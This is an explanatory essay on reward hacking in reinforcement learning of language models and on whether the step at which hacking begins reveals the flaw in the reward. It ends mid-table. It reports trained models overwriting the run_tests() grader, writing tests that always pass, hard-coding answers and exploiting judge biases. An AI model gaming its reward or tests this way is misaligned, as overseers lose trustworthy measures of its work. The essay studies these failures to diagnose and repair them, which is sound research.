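# What the timing of reward hacking onset reveals about the flaw in a reward signal

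## Reward signals, their flaws and the argument from timing

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A program or another model gives each output a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers of large language models use the method after the first phase of training on text, mainly to improve mathematics, coding and the use of tools such as search engines. The method's weakness is that the reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model may learn to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In some runs reward hacking appears within the first few updates, in some it increases gradually over hundreds, and in some it starts suddenly after a long period of apparently normal training. An engineer who sees one of these patterns may reasonably wonder whether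 the timing indicates what is wrong with the reward.

### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training, and a training step is one update of the policy. A common update algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores them, and compares the scores within the group. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step and lasted 10,400 steps.

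The comparison yields a number for each rollout, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes the tests. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and all eight compile but only two pass. The mean reward is (2 × 3.5 + 6 × 0.5) / 8 = 1.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 2.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 8 = 1.69, so the standard deviation is about 1.30.

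| Rollouts | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that pass | 3.5 | +2.25 | +1.73 |
| 6 that fail | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.58 |

The update makes the two passing programs more probable and the six failing ones less probable, by an amount that depends on each one's advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one step can change the policy, and many recipes add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The next step samples from the changed policy, so outputs resembling the two that passed should appear slightly more often, and when they do, they can be reinforced again.

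A program's advantage depends only on score differences within the group. If all eight programs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. A passing program gets a larger advantage when fewer others pass, reaching +2.65 when it is the only one of the eight. How a program got its 3.5 points does not affect its advantage.

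### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training optimises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designer wants, and usually nobody measures it during training. The proxy may come from a fixed rule, a set of tests, or a learned judge, which is a second model that scores the output. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules rather than learned judges for reasoning tasks because learned judges had been vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

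Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so leaving something out of the proxy is not always harmful.

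Skalse and colleagues proved that if every probabilistic policy is allowed, a proxy is safe from hacking only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant, and therefore useless. Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable in principle. But the definition compares policies without describing how training moves between them, so it doesn't establish whether or when a given run will reach the hack. In everyday use, the term is slightly broader than the formal definition and means that a policy raises the proxy in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

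Test overwriting is a clear example. In the coding environment of *Steering RL Training*, which Deng and colleagues also use in their own version, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. The environment defines that function before it runs the model's code, so if the model's code contains its own `run_tests()`, the new definition replaces the old one and the model in effect grades itself. Some of the trained model's replacements return without checking anything, while others hard-code the answers to a few cases and check only those.

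In the worked group, one of the two programs with 3.5 points might solve the problem while the other overwrites the tests. Both would get an advantage of +1.73, so the update would reinforce both. On a harder problem, where no rollout finds a real solution, the overwriting program would be the only one with 3.5 points and would get an advantage of +2.65.

### Three flaws and three patterns

Pan and colleagues sorted faulty rewards by kind of misspecification, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what the policy exploits, from surface features of the text to the test files. To diagnose a flaw from the timing of hacking, it is more useful to sort flaws by what an engineer would have to repair.

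A misscaled reward includes the right parts but gives them the wrong relative weights or signs. Suppose the robot's owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Every room is in the reward, yet the robot scores higher for the attic and bedroom together (proxy 2, true 2.5) than for the kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3). The equivalent mistake in the coding reward would be swapping the numbers, giving 3 points for compiling and 0.5 for passing the tests, so that a program that compiles but does nothing would get most of the available points.

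An exploitable gap is something the designer wants that the reward omits or measures only roughly, so that the score can rise without it. The robot with a proxy for the attic alone has such a gap. The best-known case is CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A second environment in *SimHack* has a similar gap. Its check accepts any program that passes the example cases printed in the prompt, so a program that memorises those cases passes even if it fails on everything else.

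An evaluator blind spot occurs when a judge, reward model or test wrongly gives high scores to a particular kind of output, even though the reward may measure the right thing in general. Wang and colleagues trace such errors to compression. A judge reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) documents a case from a related method, in which a teacher model's probabilities serve as the reward for a student model. In one teacher-student pairing, the student rarely produced pathological responses at the start, but the teacher's signal assigned them high advantage and training amplified them.

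The time courses also come in three types. In immediate collapse, the policy falls into degenerate behaviour and quality drops within the first steps. In gradual drift, the proxy keeps climbing while the true reward levels off or sinks, and no single step marks the change. In late exploitation, both rewards improve for a long period before they diverge abruptly. Skalse and colleagues sketch this curve based on earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

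The patterns describe curves and can be told apart by eye, at least in clear cases, but the flaws are harder to separate. Test overwriting could be called an evaluator blind spot, because the grader gives full marks to a recognisable class of worthless programs. It could equally be called an exploitable gap, because the designer wanted the original tests left alone and the reward has no term for that. One remedy in *Steering RL Training* adds the term by subtracting a penalty as large as the correctness reward whenever a monitor flags the trick. If an engineer added such a penalty to the reward in the worked example but set it at only 1 point, an overwriting program would still earn 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure, and the same hack would be a case of misscaling.

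This also happens outside code. OpenAI presented the circling boat as a result of using an easily measured proxy for the real goal, which makes the flaw a gap. DeepMind (2020) described the same boat as a problem of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. In its description, the points for targets had changed which behaviour was best. On that reading, the flaw is in how much reward the intermediate steps give, which is closer to misscaling.

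### The argument

The inference from timing pairs each flaw with a pattern, and the pairing has some intuitive force. Wrong weights affect the score of every rollout, so they should push the policy in the wrong direction from the first step. A gap lets the score rise through small shifts in ordinary behaviour, such as slightly longer answers or slightly less care over whatever the reward leaves out, and small shifts add up slowly. A blind spot may cover only outputs that the policy hardly ever produces. Training cannot reinforce them until they turn up in a sample, so trouble should come late. Spelled out, the argument runs:

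1. Different flaws take characteristically different times to be exploited.
2. These differences are large compared with the variation in timing that comes from other causes.
3. Engineers can measure the time of onset well enough to see the differences.

Therefore the time of onset identifies the flaw.

Practitioners already use reasoning similar to premise 1. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on the author's own training runs, gives typical step ranges for different causes of failure: the very first step for a clipping value carried over from the wrong algorithm, steps 50 to 150 for repetitive nonsense under a shaped reward with a weak KL penalty, and steps 100 to 300 for a policy that drifts from its reference model. Most of these causes lie in settings outside the reward, so the guide supports the premise only indirectly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward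 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It planted known biases in a judge and found that onset times varied substantially from one bias to another. But all of those biases are evaluator blind spots, and premise 1 needs a difference between flaws of different kinds.

Premise 2 concerns everything else that can move the onset, including the training recipe (the starting model, the prompts and their order, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate) and the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Premise 3 concerns the measurement. Onset is the step at which hacking passes a stated threshold, and researchers have to choose both the threshold and how to detect a hack.

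Bayes' rule shows how the premises fit together. Given an onset at step T, the probability of each flaw F is proportional to P(T | F) × P(F), which is how often the flaw produces an onset at that step multiplied by how common the flaw is. In an invented example, gaps typically lead to hacking around step 150 and blind spots around step 400, the two flaws are equally common, and individual runs scatter around those values in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 30 steps, an onset at step 380 is almost certainly due to a blind spot. If it is 200 steps, a blind spot is only about twice as likely as a gap. The typical times are the same in both cases, so premise 1 holds equally well, and the difference comes from premise 2. Measurement error adds to the scatter.

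Inferring the flaw from the timing of onset would be useful to an engineer because the three flaws need different repairs. Misscaled weights need new coefficients. A gap needs a new term, or a rule that makes the existing terms conditional on the thing left out. A blind spot needs changes to the evaluator, such as retraining the judge or putting the tests where the model's code cannot reach them. Reading the onset off a training curve would take almost no effort, whereas reading thousands of rollouts to identify the right repair is slow, and testing repairs by trial takes a training run each time. A single run of the larger model in *SimHack*, which is small by current standards, took about 49 hours of GPU time.

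In one of Verma's own runs, a wrong guess about the cause of a collapse led to a fix that did not last. The run trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts, one for correctness and four for good search behaviour. By step 1,000 the training score stood at about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Around step 1,300 the run collapsed. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short and doubled it, but by step 1,416 the run had collapsed again. Verma thought that changing the weights would only have moved the hack elsewhere, because the agent would still have been rewarded for search behaviour whether or not its answer was right. Verma finally chose to reward search behaviour only when the answer is correct.

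## How the onset of reward hacking is defined and measured

An engineer could date the onset in Verma's run to the collapse around step 1,300, or to a much earlier step, when held-out accuracy began to fall. Premise 3 holds only if such choices make little difference or everyone makes them the same way.

### Five moments called onset

Researchers use "onset" for at least five moments in a training run. The earliest is the first hacked rollout. It depends on a single sample, so a run that draws 1,024 rollouts per step will tend to reach it in fewer steps than one that draws 128, even if the policies are identical.

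Rapid growth starts later, once the hack is common enough for most updates to reinforce it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) documents this on a small scale. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under explicit constraints, with a hidden bonus for a planted word such as "silver". The share of outputs containing the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect defines "liftoff" as the moment when this share passes one half and stays above it, which is nearer the end of the climb than its start.

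After the true reward peaks, further training does net harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2022) optimised against a learned proxy reward model and tracked a separate "gold" reward model. The gold reward rose, peaked and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising. Not every hacked run has such a peak, because the true reward may level off instead of declining.

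Hacks dominate when they make up most of the rollouts, and by then the true reward may have been falling for a long time. When someone notices the hacking depends mostly on how they look for it. An extreme case comes from an exploratory trial in CHERRL, the test environment of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An automated detector correctly recognised hacking in a run, but it mainly compared the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to the last one, step 631. CHERRL's own rule put the onset at step 116.

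These moments can be far apart in a single run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against a test harness with three known loopholes. In one example, by step 40 the model was using an object that counts as equal to anything to exploit a loophole. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked near step 100. Hacks reached a quarter of rollouts near step 164 and about 40 percent near step 180, so they reached half after that.

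Part of the delay after step 100 comes from how a hack is defined. Beigi and colleagues count a program only if it scores at least 80 percent on the proxy tests and below 10 percent on the complete tests. Before outright hacking took over, more programs passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests. These programs lowered the true reward but were not counted as hacks.

### The published rules

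Deng and colleagues use the simplest rule. If H(t) is the share of rollouts at step t that hack, the onset is

t50 = the first step t at which H(t) ≥ 0.5

The rule takes the first crossing without smoothing, so noise can trigger it early. If the policy's real hacking rate is 45 percent, at least half of a batch of 256 independent rollouts, the default size in SimHack, would be hacks about 6 percent of the time. If the rate stayed at 45 percent for 20 steps, the chance of at least one such batch would be about 70 percent. Beigi and colleagues guard against this by requiring a hack rate of at least 25 percent at two consecutive evaluations.

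CHERRL has a more elaborate rule, which its construction makes possible. Its proxy reward is the score of a clean judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a planted feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer itself. At each step the researchers compute two quantities:

- the reward gap, which is the average of proxy reward minus clean reward over all outputs
- the shortcut share, which is the percentage of outputs showing the planted feature among those with a proxy score of at least 0.99

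The method averages the gap and the shortcut share over a five-step window, and ignores the share at steps with fewer than 20 high scorers. A candidate onset is the first step at which the gap reaches a threshold g and the share reaches a threshold m. Three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of m (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent) give 12 candidates. The reported onset is the most frequent candidate, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

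Each output earns either a 0.5 bonus or nothing, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16 percent of outputs earn the bonus, and a gap of 0.12 means 24 percent. CHERRL therefore places the onset at a point where hacking is still a minority behaviour under SimHack's rule.

A third kind of rule is based on damage to the model's performance rather than on hacks. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in fewer words. They count a run as collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a task-specific limit (500 tokens for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example) and its accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 steps or more. They evaluated checkpoints only every 200 steps, so their evaluations cannot locate a collapse more precisely than that. Readers also cannot reapply the rule to the results table, because it lists total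 tokens rather than reasoning tokens.

Even with a fixed threshold, researchers must decide whether a failed attempt counts as hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code. The models tried this in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests contained cases that the model's own solution could not pass. Around step 10 the models turned to honest solutions, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that only print a message and always pass. The hacking starts at step 0 if attempts count and at about step 25 if only successes do. The pattern recurred across five seeds for each model. Deng and colleagues, who use the same reward values, count failed attempts too.

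### One curve under several rules

An invented run shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In this run, every output that earns the proxy reward is either an honest solution or a hack, so the proxy column is the sum of the other two.

| Step | Hacks (%) | True reward (%) | Proxy reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 200 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| 300 | 36 | 32 | 68 |
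| 400 | 52 | 24 | 76 |
| 500 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the first hack turned up at step 12, and that the values change in a straight line between rows.

| Rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| First hacked rollout | 12 |
| Start of rapid growth | 100 |
| Peak of the true reward | 200 |
| A quarter of rollouts hack | 245 |
| Half of rollouts hack | 388 |
| An engineer reads the outputs at the end | 500 |

In the earlier Bayes example, hacking typically began around step 150 for gaps and around step 400 for blind spots, with a scatter of 30 steps. An engineer who dated the onset by the peak of the true reward would conclude that this run almost certainly had a gap, while one who waited for half the rollouts to hack would be just as sure it had a blind spot.

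Using one rule for all onset times, including the typical times, removes the worst errors, but the order of two runs can still depend on the threshold. For example, suppose a second run has no hacks until step 300, after which their share rises by 2 percentage points per step. It reaches one quarter at step 313, later than the run in the table (step 245), but reaches one half at step 325, before that run does (step 388).

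CHERRL contains a real pair of this type. Two of its runs trained the same model on the same instruction-following data, but one had a planted bias for a rigid three-part format and the other had a planted bias for self-praise.

| Planted bias | Reported onset | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

Raising a threshold can only delay a candidate onset, so each interval starts at the onset under the loosest pair of thresholds and ends at the onset under the strictest. Format hacking therefore comes before self-praise by 177 steps under the loosest pair, but by only 49 under the strictest. It comes first throughout CHERRL's range of thresholds, but it may not at SimHack's threshold. In a separate count in CHERRL, format hacking took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. At that pace, it would not reach half until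 around step 590, roughly 100 steps after self-praise had passed every threshold in the sweep.

That separate count also shows the format shortcut at 20 percent by step 171, 130 steps before the reported onset. It uses a different smoothing method and has no condition on the reward gap. The missing condition probably explains the 130-step difference.

The interval is wide because the format shortcut spreads slowly, not because people cannot recognise it. Five of the paper's authors independently rated 120 outputs from four runs on a three-level scale, without knowing which step each came from. All five agreed on 85 outputs, and on 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level. Recognising individual hacks more accurately would not remove the uncertainty.

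An analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the curve can choose when onset appears to occur. For the related problem of monitoring new software releases, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixing the statistic and the sampling plan before looking at the data. CHERRL's 12 prespecified pairs follow the same principle and also show how sensitive each onset is.

### Steps, rollouts and KL divergence

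Each training step is one update, but batch size and learning rate vary between recipes. Prime Intellect's runs used 128 rollouts per step at a learning rate of 0.0001. SimHack's default was 256 rollouts per step at 0.00007, and some of its recipes used 1,024. By step 100, these three set-ups have processed 12,800, 25,600 and 102,400 rollouts. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of Prime Intellect's. An onset at step 100 in one paper and step 300 in another is therefore not evidence that the first hack was easier to find or spread faster.

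Counting rollouts instead of steps works well for measuring the search for a rare hack, because each rollout is one chance to find it. It is less suitable for the growth phase, because doubling the rollouts per step gives each update a more accurate estimate of which outputs score well but doesn't double the number of updates.

KL divergence seems a fairer way to time onset, because it measures how much the policy itself has changed, whatever the batch size or learning rate. But Wang and colleagues point out that it combines all changes in the policy into one number. A model that has adopted a harmless new style can have the same KL divergence as one that has learned to cheat.

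KL divergence also depends on how rare the hack was to begin with. If a hack's share of outputs rises from p₀ to p, the KL divergence per output must be at least

p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

If a hack goes from 10 percent of answers to 50 percent, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point must be at least about 0.5 nats. If the hack starts at 0.1 percent, the minimum is about 2.8 nats. Rarer hacks therefore require a larger change in the policy to reach 50 percent, whichever flaw makes them profitable. Training logs often show the divergence per token, and 2.8 nats averaged over a 1,000-token answer is only 0.0028 per token, which other changes in the policy can easily hide.

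*Predictable GRPO* (2026) instead plots progress on held-out problems against progress in the training reward, so a healthy run follows the diagonal and a hacked one falls below it. This makes runs of different lengths comparable, but an engineer needs to know where the training reward will level off. In two of the paper's runs, with four rollouts per prompt, the held-out reward lagged throughout training, so this measure showed no later point that could be called the onset.

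Training steps work well enough as a unit for measuring onset within a single laboratory that keeps its training recipe fixed. Typical onset times from one paper are not a reliable guide to another paper's training run unless someone first converts them to the same unit of training time and checks that both papers define onset the same way.

### Runs that end before a hack appears

Some training runs end before any hacking begins. Two of CHERRL's eight planted biases produced no hacking within the usual training time, and the authors suspect the model would have needed much longer to find them. EleutherAI, which had built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly unless asked to look for hacks.

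A run can also show a lot of hacking without a recorded onset. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word was "Tuesday", which the starting model used in 0.16 percent of its stories about an ancient forest. By the end of training at step 100, it appeared in 47.7 percent. Hacking had not begun under the one-half rule, although 47.7 percent would pass any of CHERRL's thresholds for the shortcut share. Another word, "whisper", already appeared in 84 percent of stories before training, so its onset was step 0. A fixed threshold cannot separate what the model learned in training from what it already did, but measuring the rise above the base rate would.

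Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the onset comes at some unknown point after the last step. Leaving these runs out makes hacking seem to start earlier than it does, because only the runs with early onsets remain. Deng and colleagues instead assign the final step as the onset. This keeps the median correct if fewer than half the runs are censored, but can produce odd results otherwise. For their recipe with a learning rate of 0.00003, SimHack's predictions and a comparison based on five real runs both show an error of exactly zero, most likely because nearly all the runs, real and simulated, received the same final step.

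A censored run carries some information about the flaw, but the calculation must use the probability of no onset by the end of the run. In the earlier example with the wide scatter of 200 steps, a run would reach step 300 without onset about 23 percent of the time if the flaw were a gap, about 69 percent if it were a blind spot, and every time if the reward had no flaw. If the three were equally likely beforehand, such a run would make the probabilities 12 percent for a gap, 36 percent for a blind spot and 52 percent for no flaw. With a scatter of 30 steps, the same run would practically rule out a gap, but it still could not distinguish a blind spot from no flaw.

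Finding no hacks among N rollouts also puts an upper limit on how common the hack was. With 95 percent confidence, the average rate was below about 3/N, or roughly 1 in 8,500 for 100 steps of 256 rollouts. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* explores a way to estimate far smaller rates by sampling from a distribution in which hacks are more common and then correcting for the difference. If the estimated rate made even one hack during the run very unlikely, an engineer could conclude that training would probably not produce a hacking model. Such estimates are difficult because the sampling has to cover the great many texts that can carry out the same hack.

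### Where the true reward comes from

Most of these rules need a measure of the true reward or a reliable label for each hack, which ordinary training lacks. SimHack has a full set of hidden tests for every problem. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model as the gold standard, so their true reward was also synthetic. CHERRL's reward gap is known exactly because the researchers added the bonus themselves, and they note that the true quality of an output usually can't be observed in other settings.

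Onset is harder to measure when an independent judge replaces CHERRL's clean judge. CHERRL compared its clean judge with human scores and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within CHERRL, this error cancels out of the reward gap because the proxy is the same clean score plus the bonus. It would not reliably cancel for an engineer who compares the training judge with a different judge, and it is about as large as the gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 that mark an onset in CHERRL. Averaging over many outputs would reduce the random part of the error, but not any consistent bias in the second judge.

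Staged experiments also count mainly the hacks that researchers anticipated. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled set of loopholes may not capture the diversity of real hacking. According to Prime Intellect, much of the evidence on unstaged hacking comes from reports written after researchers noticed a problem in a deployed model and traced it back to the reward. These reports leave out hacks that nobody noticed, and slow, subtle hacks probably go unnoticed more often than others. If so, published onset times would make hacking look more abrupt than it is in ordinary training.

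## Why a hack takes time to spread through a policy

Hundreds of updates can pass between the first hacked rollout and the step where half of all rollouts hack. A small mathematical model explains much of this delay. The policy first has to produce the hack by chance (discovery), and then successive updates make it more common (amplification). Premise 1 depends on which properties of a flaw can lengthen or shorten these phases.

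### Discovery

Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy actually samples. Suppose the policy hacks with probability p₀ at the start, which is the base rate, and each step draws B rollouts. A step contains no hack with probability (1 − p₀)^B, so the expected wait for the first hack is

1 / (1 − (1 − p₀)^B) ≈ 1 / (B p₀) steps

The approximation holds as long as B p₀ is well below 1. For a hack with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected wait until it first appears is about 78 steps with 128 rollouts per step and about 10 steps with 1,024. The hack appears within a tenth of the expected time in about one run in ten, and takes more than three times the expected time in about one in twenty.

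Whether a very rare hack appears at all depends on the size of the run. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* produced about 5.3 million rollouts, at 512 per step. A hack with a base rate of one in a million would probably have appeared several times in that run, and the expected wait for the first appearance would be about 1,950 steps. A run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each would have a 1.3 percent chance of producing it at all. These figures assume the base rate stays constant until the first hack, although training on the honest task can raise or lower it.

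The update that follows the first hack usually makes similar outputs only slightly more probable, so the second hack may take almost as long to appear as the first.

### Amplification

In the simplest model of amplification, a policy hacks with probability p and answers honestly otherwise, and a hack earns D more reward than an honest answer. The average reward is then pD above the honest reward, so a hack has an advantage of (1 − p)D and an honest answer has an advantage of −pD.

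The policy stores one adjustable number for each behaviour, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. As Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives, plain policy gradient (the basic method, without division by the standard deviation) changes each logit in proportion to the behaviour's probability times its advantage. For the hack this product is p(1 − p)D, and for the honest answer it is −p(1 − p)D. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of hacking, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative while hacks are in the minority and zero when they reach one half. In units of time that absorb the learning rate and other constants, the log-odds grow at the rate

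D p(1 − p)

Adding up the time from p₀ to one half gives

t½ = (1/D) × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] ≈ 1/(D p₀)

where the approximation is for rare hacks. Rarity costs so much time because a rare hack seldom appears in the batch, so few updates reinforce it.

Other update rules give different times. The natural policy gradient measures an update by how much it changes the output probabilities rather than how much it changes the parameters. In this model, it adds each behaviour's full advantage to its logit, however rare the behaviour is. The log-odds therefore grow at the constant rate D and reach zero after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/D.

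GRPO, in the version that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, divides every advantage by the group's standard deviation. When only two scores are possible, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the plain growth rate by it leaves √(p(1 − p)), and the time to one half becomes

t½ = 2(1 − 2p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀))

The division cancels D by scaling every difference in score to the same size, so a hack worth 3 extra points spreads no faster than one worth 0.01.

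| Update rule | Time to one half | Base rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | D halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | about 1/(D p₀) | 9.4 times as long | twice as long |
| Constant growth in log-odds | ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/D | 1.5 times as long | twice as long |
| Advantages divided by standard deviation | 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) | 3.2 times as long | no change |

Most of this time passes while hacks are still hard to see. If a hack starts in 0.1 percent of rollouts and spreads by plain policy gradient, the climb to 10 percent takes up 99 percent of the time needed to reach 50 percent. That share is 92 percent if the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the reward, and 68 percent if the log-odds of the hack grow at a constant rate. On a training curve, it looks as if exploitation started late, although neither the reward nor the training recipe changes when the curve turns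 upward.

The formulas use the average update, which already accounts for steps without any hacks, so the amplification time shouldn't simply be added to the discovery time. The wait for the first hack matters separately when hacks are so rare that a run's actual updates differ greatly from the average, or when the learning rate is so high that a single hack noticeably shifts the policy.

### When the size of the bonus matters again

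D cancels exactly only when hacking is the sole source of differences in score. Honest answers usually differ in score too. If their scores have a standard deviation of σ, and hacks vary just as much around their own higher average, GRPO divides by √(σ² + D²p(1 − p)). Suppose a hack earns 0.5 extra (D = 0.5) and makes up 1 percent of outputs (p = 0.01). After division, its average lead over honest answers is about 10 if σ is 0, but only about 1 if σ is 0.5. While hacks are rare, the divisor is close to σ, so the lead is roughly D/σ and a larger bonus does speed up the hack.

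The formula also assumes that each group is large enough for the standard deviation of its scores to match that of the policy as a whole. In a group of eight, a lone hack gets an advantage of at most 2.65, and when hacks are much rarer than one in eight, most groups contain none. The time for the hack rate to reach one half is then roughly proportional to 1/p₀, as under plain policy gradient. It still doesn't depend on D if hacking is the only source of score differences.

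Getting better at the task honestly also slows the hack's spread, because it shrinks D. For a hack that always gets full marks, D is the average reward that honest attempts miss. Geodesic simulated a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks faithfully, alongside a hack that always works. When hacking and faithful work started out equally likely, the policy moved towards hacking. When hacking started out much rarer, the policy first learned to do the tasks faithfully and turned to the hack only under further training. By then D had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.2, and under plain policy gradient, a D one fifth as large takes five times as long to have the same effect. Both runs used the same reward, but the one with the rarer hack followed the pattern of late exploitation.

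This account treats the hack as one behaviour, although a language model can carry out the same trick in many different texts. Work on mathematics gives this simplification some support. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) compared solutions that a model wrote to the same problems. Reinforcing one solution tended to make others with the same method more probable, while solutions with different methods affected each other weakly or negatively. Hacks that share a method may well become more probable together in the same way, though the experiment did not include any hacks.

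### A hidden word in a small model

Prime Intellect's planted words come close to the two-behaviour model, because a text either contains the word or doesn't. The company's one-billion-parameter model was Llama 3.2 1B, and each run lasted 100 steps. A typical prompt in the study asks for five lower-case sentences about the benefits of exercise, with no commas, the word "energy" at least twice and several other constraints. Simple programs check each constraint, which gives the visible score. The reward is

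(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where the hidden score is 1 if the text contains the planted word and 0 if not, and w is the weight of the hidden part. The prompts never mention the bonus.

To vary the base rate, Prime Intellect used an open-ended prompt for a story about an ancient forest, with no constraints, and planted a different word in each run. Of the six words, only "whisper" was common from the start. The other five had to spread:

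| Planted word | Base rate | Steps to one half | Plain policy gradient | Constant growth in log-odds | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 26 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 431 | 29 | 88 |

The last three columns apply the formulas to the published base rates. Each formula has an unknown constant, set here so that "forgotten" takes the observed 11 steps.

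This comparison depends on how the study computed advantages, which its write-up doesn't specify. According to *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, Prime Intellect's guide to its training software from the same month, the default is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Later documentation lists the same default. If the study used it, plain policy gradient should fit best, but it fits worst. "Tuesday" had almost reached one half by step 100, while the plain formula predicts a much lower value at that step. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the closest fit for the rare words, but the study probably didn't do that.

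The optimiser could explain part of the mismatch. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. When stories' rewards differ only by the bonus, this keeps the updates from becoming tiny while the word is rare, so the log-odds could grow at a nearly constant rate. That would be consistent with "midnight", which fits the constant-growth formula almost exactly. "Ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" took much longer, perhaps because many batches contained no example of the word and so provided little gradient to scale up.

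Prime Intellect offers a different account. It found that above a base rate of about 1 percent, each doubling saves 3 to 5 steps. Below that, it says, the relationship flattens because most of the time is spent searching for the word. "Ocean" and "copper", at 44 and 45 steps, do look flat. Over the whole range, though, rarity adds more steps below 1 percent than above it. "Midnight" is five times rarer than "forgotten" and takes 7 more steps, while "ocean" is about three times rarer than "midnight" and takes 26 more. The search is also shorter than this account requires. At 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" should turn up within the first six steps on average, so nearly all of its 100 steps are spent on amplification.

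The base rates are too uncertain to show which formula is right. All six are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 sampled stories, of which one contained "Tuesday", two "copper" and three "ocean". One hit in 640 is compatible with any true rate between about 0.004 and 0.9 percent, so "Tuesday" may have been much rarer than "copper" at the start, or more common. The words also differ in how well they suit the story, since copper keys and copper-coloured leaves fit an ancient forest better than a day of the week does. The table shows only that rarer words tend to take longer.

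It does support the study's warning that a low base rate does not by itself prevent a hack from spreading, at least down to about one output in several hundred. If a hack is much rarer than that, a run of fixed length may end before the first example appears.

### How the visible task changes the onset

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden bonus for "silver" the same and changed only how the visible score worked.

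| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half the outputs contained the word |
|---|---|---|
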